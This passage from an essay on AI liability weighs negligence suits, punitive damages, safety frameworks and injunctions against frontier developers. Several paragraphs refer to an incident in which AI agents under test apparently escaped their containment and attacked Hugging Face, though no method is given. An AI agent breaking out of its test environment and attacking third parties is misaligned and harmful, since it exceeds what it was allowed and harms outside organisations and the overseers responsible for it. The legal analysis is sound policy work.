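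A firm's managers also care about their own lives, reputations and freedom, and these concerns may well restrain them more than the risk of losses to the firm. But they would have these concerns even without liability law.

### Harm without a claimant

A lawsuit also needs somebody to bring it. When a person dies, relatives or the estate can usually sue. If a disaster killed whole communities, few relatives might remain, and courts might not be working. If nobody survived, the developer could expect to pay nothing, regardless of its wealth or how clear the law was.

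Victims of less extreme harms can also be left without a claim, because they cannot show that a particular system caused their harm. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious attacks on hospitals every year, and a newly released model makes attacks easier and raises the number to 130. The model causes 30 of the attacks, but nobody can tell which 30. Each hospital can show only a 23% chance (30 out of 130) that its attack would not have happened without the model. A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities would reject all 130 claims. The developer would then pay nothing for the 30 extra attacks, even if releasing the model was plainly careless.

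A court could award each hospital 23% of its loss, as the Osaka court did with different percentages in the Minamata disease case. The developer would then pay about the right total, but the court would need reliable figures on how many attacks the model caused. Researchers would struggle to produce those figures if several capable models came out in the same year.

Nobody can sue for damages over a near miss either. Most of the incidents that California counts may have injured nobody outside OpenAI, although each may have involved a weakness that could cause serious harm next time.

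### What smaller incidents can teach

The best reply to all this is that the same weakness may cause smaller incidents before it causes a catastrophe. Weil's case for punitive damages rests on these incidents, since developers would pay damages while they can still afford them and still have time to change.

Punitive damages for small incidents can deter some catastrophic risks. Suppose our $100 billion firm has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing the $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the expected payment is only $10 million, so the firm does not bear the other $990 million. If the same weakness causes a small incident about once every five years, a court could make up the difference by adding about $5 billion in punitive damages each time. The firm could pay that and would have a strong reason to fix the weakness.

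With the original 1% risk, the same calculation gives about $495 billion per incident, nearly five times what the company owns. No award can make a company bear a yearly risk as large as its whole value. The company's only sensible response is not to run the system.

American law would also prevent the smaller award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If the small incident caused $10 million of damage, the punitive award could hardly exceed $90 million, less than 2% of the $5 billion needed. Weil's version of the argument would therefore work only if constitutional doctrine changed or the payment took a different form, such as a fine that a legislature sets according to the risk.

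Small incidents can matter in court even without large awards, because they make similar harm easier to foresee. But the attack on Hugging Face, for example, does not make it easier to foresee a different kind of harm, such as a model helping someone design a disease.

People also have to hear about an incident to learn from it. Hugging Face asked for the agents' full traces, which could help other companies defend themselves, but it had no legal means of getting them without suing. California did better with an investigative subpoena, which Bonta's office served on OpenAI on 30 September. Less than seven weeks later, the complaint made public the number of incidents OpenAI had acknowledged. That is a point in favour of public enforcement, and the state obtained the number without proving that anybody had suffered a loss.

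### Safety frameworks as evidence of reasonable care

To decide negligence cases, courts will also need some account of what a careful frontier developer does, and the most likely source is the developers' own safety frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish one, describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply if a model has them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which METI mentions in its survey of foreign law, requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

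Like Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, a developer's framework could be used in a negligence case to show what careful firms do. If the developer broke its own rules, a claimant could also use them to show that it knew of the danger and what to do about it. A&O Shearman think the extensive safeguards of established model developers may be enough to show reasonable care.

The risk is that the industry would set its own standard. A developer can avoid breaking commitments by making few of them, or by rewriting its framework when one becomes inconvenient. If every lab tested agents in environments that failed to contain them, each could cite the others' practice in its defense.

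Courts do not have to accept that defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court in New York considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. Without working radios, their crews missed forecasts that would have led careful masters to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. The same reasoning would apply to OpenAI's comment about every major lab if the company could have contained the agents.

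If no lab knows how to contain such agents reliably, OpenAI's position improves, and the case becomes the one Hawthorne worries about, in which reasonable care cannot remove the risk. A court could still say that a careful company would not have run the test. The tug owner, after all, did not have to send tugs to sea without radios. But American judges have usually been reluctant to call a whole activity negligent.

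Guidance could be useful here. A ministry or panel could read the published frameworks, choose the precautions a careful developer should take when testing dangerous capabilities, and publish the list before the next accident. A judge would not have to follow the list, but it would come from someone other than the defendants.

### Whether the routes fail for the same reason

Both routes fail on an incident the size of the Hugging Face attack, but for different reasons. Japan's guidance falls short because METI chose simple cases about ordinary business uses. In the next version, METI could add a case about a developer testing its own agents, which would require no change in the law. American negligence law could already apply to the attack, but Hugging Face had little to gain from suing, and the people who did sue had to rely on statutes about deception, nuisance and hacking. Better guidance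 might make a negligence case cheaper to win, but it would not give Hugging Face a reason to sue.

Neither guidance nor a court can make a developer pay more than it has, so both routes fall short when the harm exceeds what the developer owns. A strict liability statute has the same limit, which is why the third camp's proposals for compulsory insurance matter more here than its proposals about fault. Insurance would help only up to the amount insurers are willing to cover, and no insurer would cover $10 trillion.

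A rule that forbids a dangerous test until the developer can contain it does not depend on the developer's wealth. Regulators usually make such rules, but a court can come close by granting an injunction, which California, Florida and LASST are seeking. If California wins, a judge in San Francisco will have to decide what OpenAI must do before it tests its next model, with the evidence from one lawsuit and no official standard to start from.
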